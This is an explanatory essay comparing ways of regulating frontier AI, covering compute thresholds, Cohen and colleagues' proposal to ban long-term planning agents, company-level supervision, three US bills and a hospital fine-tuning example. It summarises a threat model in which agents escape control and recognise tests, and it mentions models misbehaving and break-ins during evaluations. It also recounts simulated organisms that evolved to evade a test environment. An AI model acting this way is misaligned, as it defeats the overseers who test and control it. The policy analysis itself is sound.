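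The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the provider can contest this and the Commission can designate smaller models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model or a substantially modified version, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

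These thresholds only determine who has duties and do not approve a way of training, so a developer could switch to a much more dangerous training objective without crossing either threshold. They can also miss capable models. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification that this figure includes training after the initial stage. A commenter there adds that the strongest models may still have used more, because Kaplan said only "most".

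IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers, and it expects this change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

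A lower threshold helps for a while. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and would fall below the new threshold in the third. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more models that are no longer close to the frontier.

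It is also unclear which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs and the operations another model used to write the training data. Suppose the final run took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, a failed run 1.5 × 10²⁵ and the written data 10²⁵. The model exceeds California's threshold only if all three count. Ball and Ramakrishnan also cite o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It did better than many larger models at mathematics and programming, partly because it used more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold does not measure.

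Other measures have weaknesses too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which can give a model much of its skill. A law could instead refer to dangerous behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for it.

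### Agents that nobody can test safely

A proposal in *Science* would regulate the training procedure more directly. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, consider *long-term planning agents*. These are systems that choose plans according to how well they expect them to serve a goal over a long period. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect reward over many months would be one. Their argument has four steps:

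1. People can interrupt such an agent or withhold its reward, so a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to escape their control.
2. It will try only if it expects to succeed, and it may be able to tell whether a test gives it a real opportunity.
3. A test without a real opportunity is safe, but good behaviour in it provides little evidence about what the agent would do with one.
4. A test with a real opportunity is informative, but the agent may take the opportunity and cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

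No test of such an agent is then both safe and informative. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Developers would also have to report resources that could be used to build these agents, such as powerful trained models. The rule would apply before there is a trained policy to test, and a permitted model would no longer be permitted if developers added long-term reinforcement learning to it.

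One objection to the first step is that training with reward does not have to produce a policy that seeks reward, as Turner argued, so an agent trained this way may have no incentive to escape. Regulators would then be banning some harmless agents. Cohen and colleagues could answer that a regulator cannot tell the harmless agents from the others, which is the point of their argument.

The third and fourth steps are too strong for the models of 2026. Mythos 5 behaved badly in simulated exercises, so a test without a real opportunity can still be informative when a model is reckless or judges its situation poorly. Researchers can also change a model's beliefs about its grader without giving it any real power, as Højmark and colleagues did. These methods become less useful as models get better at recognising tests. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect testing to fail at some level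 of ability, but no way to find that level.

Testers might try to avoid the dilemma by giving an agent small opportunities to misbehave, such as access to a real bank account with £100 in it. If the agent steals the money, it fails the test and the loss is at most £100. If it leaves the money alone, it may be honest, or it may have calculated that £100 was not worth the risk of being caught.

A ban would also have to specify how long a period counts as "long-term", since developers already train models on tasks that take hours or days. Inspectors would need access to training code and rewards, because the finished weights do not reveal them. Koonin (2026) argues in a Hoover Institution paper that governments can broadly regulate how people use AI within their borders, but that limits on frontier development are much harder to enforce because it is difficult to verify what developers do. A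 country that enforced the ban would also give up useful agents that its competitors might build anyway.

### Companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply regulation mainly to companies. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They also leave open how strict the duties should be, which could range from publishing information to inspections like those of nuclear plants.

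Regulators can approve a drug as a product because nothing the manufacturer does later will usually make a pill it has already shipped more dangerous. They supervise a bank as a company because its products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers is more like the bank, since it can change the model, the filters or the monitoring at any time. The comparison with banks is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't change other people's copies after release.

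A company can also pose dangers that don't come from any one model. Thieves might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the safety tests. Two models that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, such as a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weak model that can supply it. METR looked beyond single models for similar reasons when it assessed four companies.

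Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A covered developer would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to greatly increase capability or create a substantial risk of severe harm, whether that meant training a new model or connecting an old one to new tools. No single change would void an approval, because the duties would continue for as long as the company met the spending test.

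Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries, so that three spend $400 million each and none reaches $1 billion. But banking and labour law already have rules for adding up the activities of businesses under common control, and evasion would be easy to notice among so few developers. The second, which they consider more serious, is that smaller companies may eventually build dangerous models. They admit they have no very good answer to this. Such a company could start from a downloaded model and spend far less than $1 billion.

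A further risk of closely supervising a few large companies is that the industry will come to control its regulator. Lawfare examines a proposed self-regulatory organisation for AI that officials in the US executive branch are considering. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, and a government agency would supervise it. To guard against industry control, Lawfare recommends carefully designing the organisation's governance and its relationship with the agency. Regulating companies also reveals little about a particular product, because a well-run company can still sell a tool that is unsuitable for a particular hospital.

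California's law mixes these approaches. The size of a training run and the company's revenue trigger the law's main duties, and several of those duties, such as following a safety framework, concern the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such mixtures as a sensible intermediate step.

### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind, though the government already intervenes. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. Members of Congress have made three main proposals to replace this with a legal process. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December, when none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block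 dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | What its main controls attach to |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Bill | The model, which needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Revised bill | The model and its developer, with no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | The model, its development and the company |

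The MONITOR Act is the clearest case of approving a model. The FRONTIER Act began closer to regulating companies. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original July version would have set duties, including audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, according to the developer's size. Representative Obernolte, who sponsored that version, has not formally joined Trahan's revision.

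The SAFE AI Act covers the most. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also regulate the training procedure by limiting how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, and by requiring human oversight of AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' announcement of 19 November, also promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The emergency powers would apply almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

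Korzekwa (2023) gives one reason why a bill might also regulate development. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* criticises policies in which a developer builds an AI, tests it and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. These policies assume that a test can reveal whether a finished AI is safe and that little harm happens before release. Korzekwa thinks both assumptions fail for advanced AI.

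Korzekwa cites an experiment by Charles Ofria with simulated organisms that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his program paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any that copied faster. Copying rates later rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop copying there. Selection by a test can therefore produce a policy that passes it without becoming safer, even if the policy, like these tiny programs, has no understanding of what a test is.

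The 2026 break-ins support Korzekwa's second point. They happened while evaluators were testing the models, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have prevented them. Such a rule might lead to more incidents, because developers would need to run more tests of dangerous abilities to get approval. A regulator that requires these tests should therefore set conditions for them, such as physical disconnection from the internet. The AI Act has a gap here because it generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

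Korzekwa accepts that product rules may be useful alongside other measures. The objection is also much weaker for narrow products. X-ray software can do little damage in a laboratory, and doctors can check its answers against what later happened to the patients.

### A fine-tuned model with access to hospital records

A hypothetical example shows how much the regimes differ. A developer that spends several billion dollars a year trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and completes all the tests the law requires. A small software company then fine-tunes the model on 200 million tokens of medical text. It connects the fine-tuned model to a hospital's records so that it can read patients' notes, draft letters for doctors to check and, later, write some entries directly.

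Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so if the model has 100 billion parameters, the fine-tuning takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Under the European guidelines, the software company would become the model's provider only if the fine-tuning took more than 80,000 times as many.

| Regime | What regulators would re-examine | What they would not |
|---|---|---|
| Use and system: EU high-risk rules | The whole tool, if its new purpose is high-risk | The tool, if it only drafts routine letters |
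| Model: EU general-purpose rules | Nothing new, because the fine-tuning is too small | The fine-tuned weights and the access to records |
| Training procedure: California's threshold | Nothing, because the total is below 10²⁶ | The fine-tuned weights and the access to records |
| Training procedure: proposal by Cohen and colleagues | Whether the fine-tuning produces a long-term planner | The access to records |
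| Company: Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | How the original developer manages risks from customers' changes | The software company, which spends too little, and the hospital |

Under the European rules, whether a tool is high-risk depends more on its purpose than on its power. A tool that ranks emergency patients is high-risk even if it sees only their symptoms, while one that drafts letters probably isn't, even if it can read every patient's notes. A tool that recommends treatment may also count as a medical device. In the United States, a plan for changes that regulators approve in advance could cover further retraining of such a device, but not a new intended use. Privacy law would govern access to the records in any of these cases, but it mostly doesn't address whether the model gives the right dose.

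Under the rule from Cohen and colleagues, the training objective matters. Teaching the model to imitate good letters would probably be acceptable. Rewarding it when fewer patients return to hospital within a year would train it to plan over a long period. It might learn to improve care, or to discourage sick people from coming back.

Regulators could also miss a danger by approving the new weights and the new access separately. Suppose the original model gets a dose wrong in one letter in 10,000, and fine-tuning raises this to five in 10,000 because the training text used one hospital's abbreviations. Doctors catch 95 per cent of the errors in drafts, but nobody checks what the model writes directly into the records. The table shows how many errors per 10,000 documents would get through.

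| | Drafts that doctors check | Direct entries |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.05 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.25 | 5 |

If the tolerable limit is 2, either change is acceptable alone, but the two together are not. Finding this out requires assessing the fine-tuned model with its actual permissions. The European high-risk rules provide for such an assessment only if the tool's purpose is high-risk.
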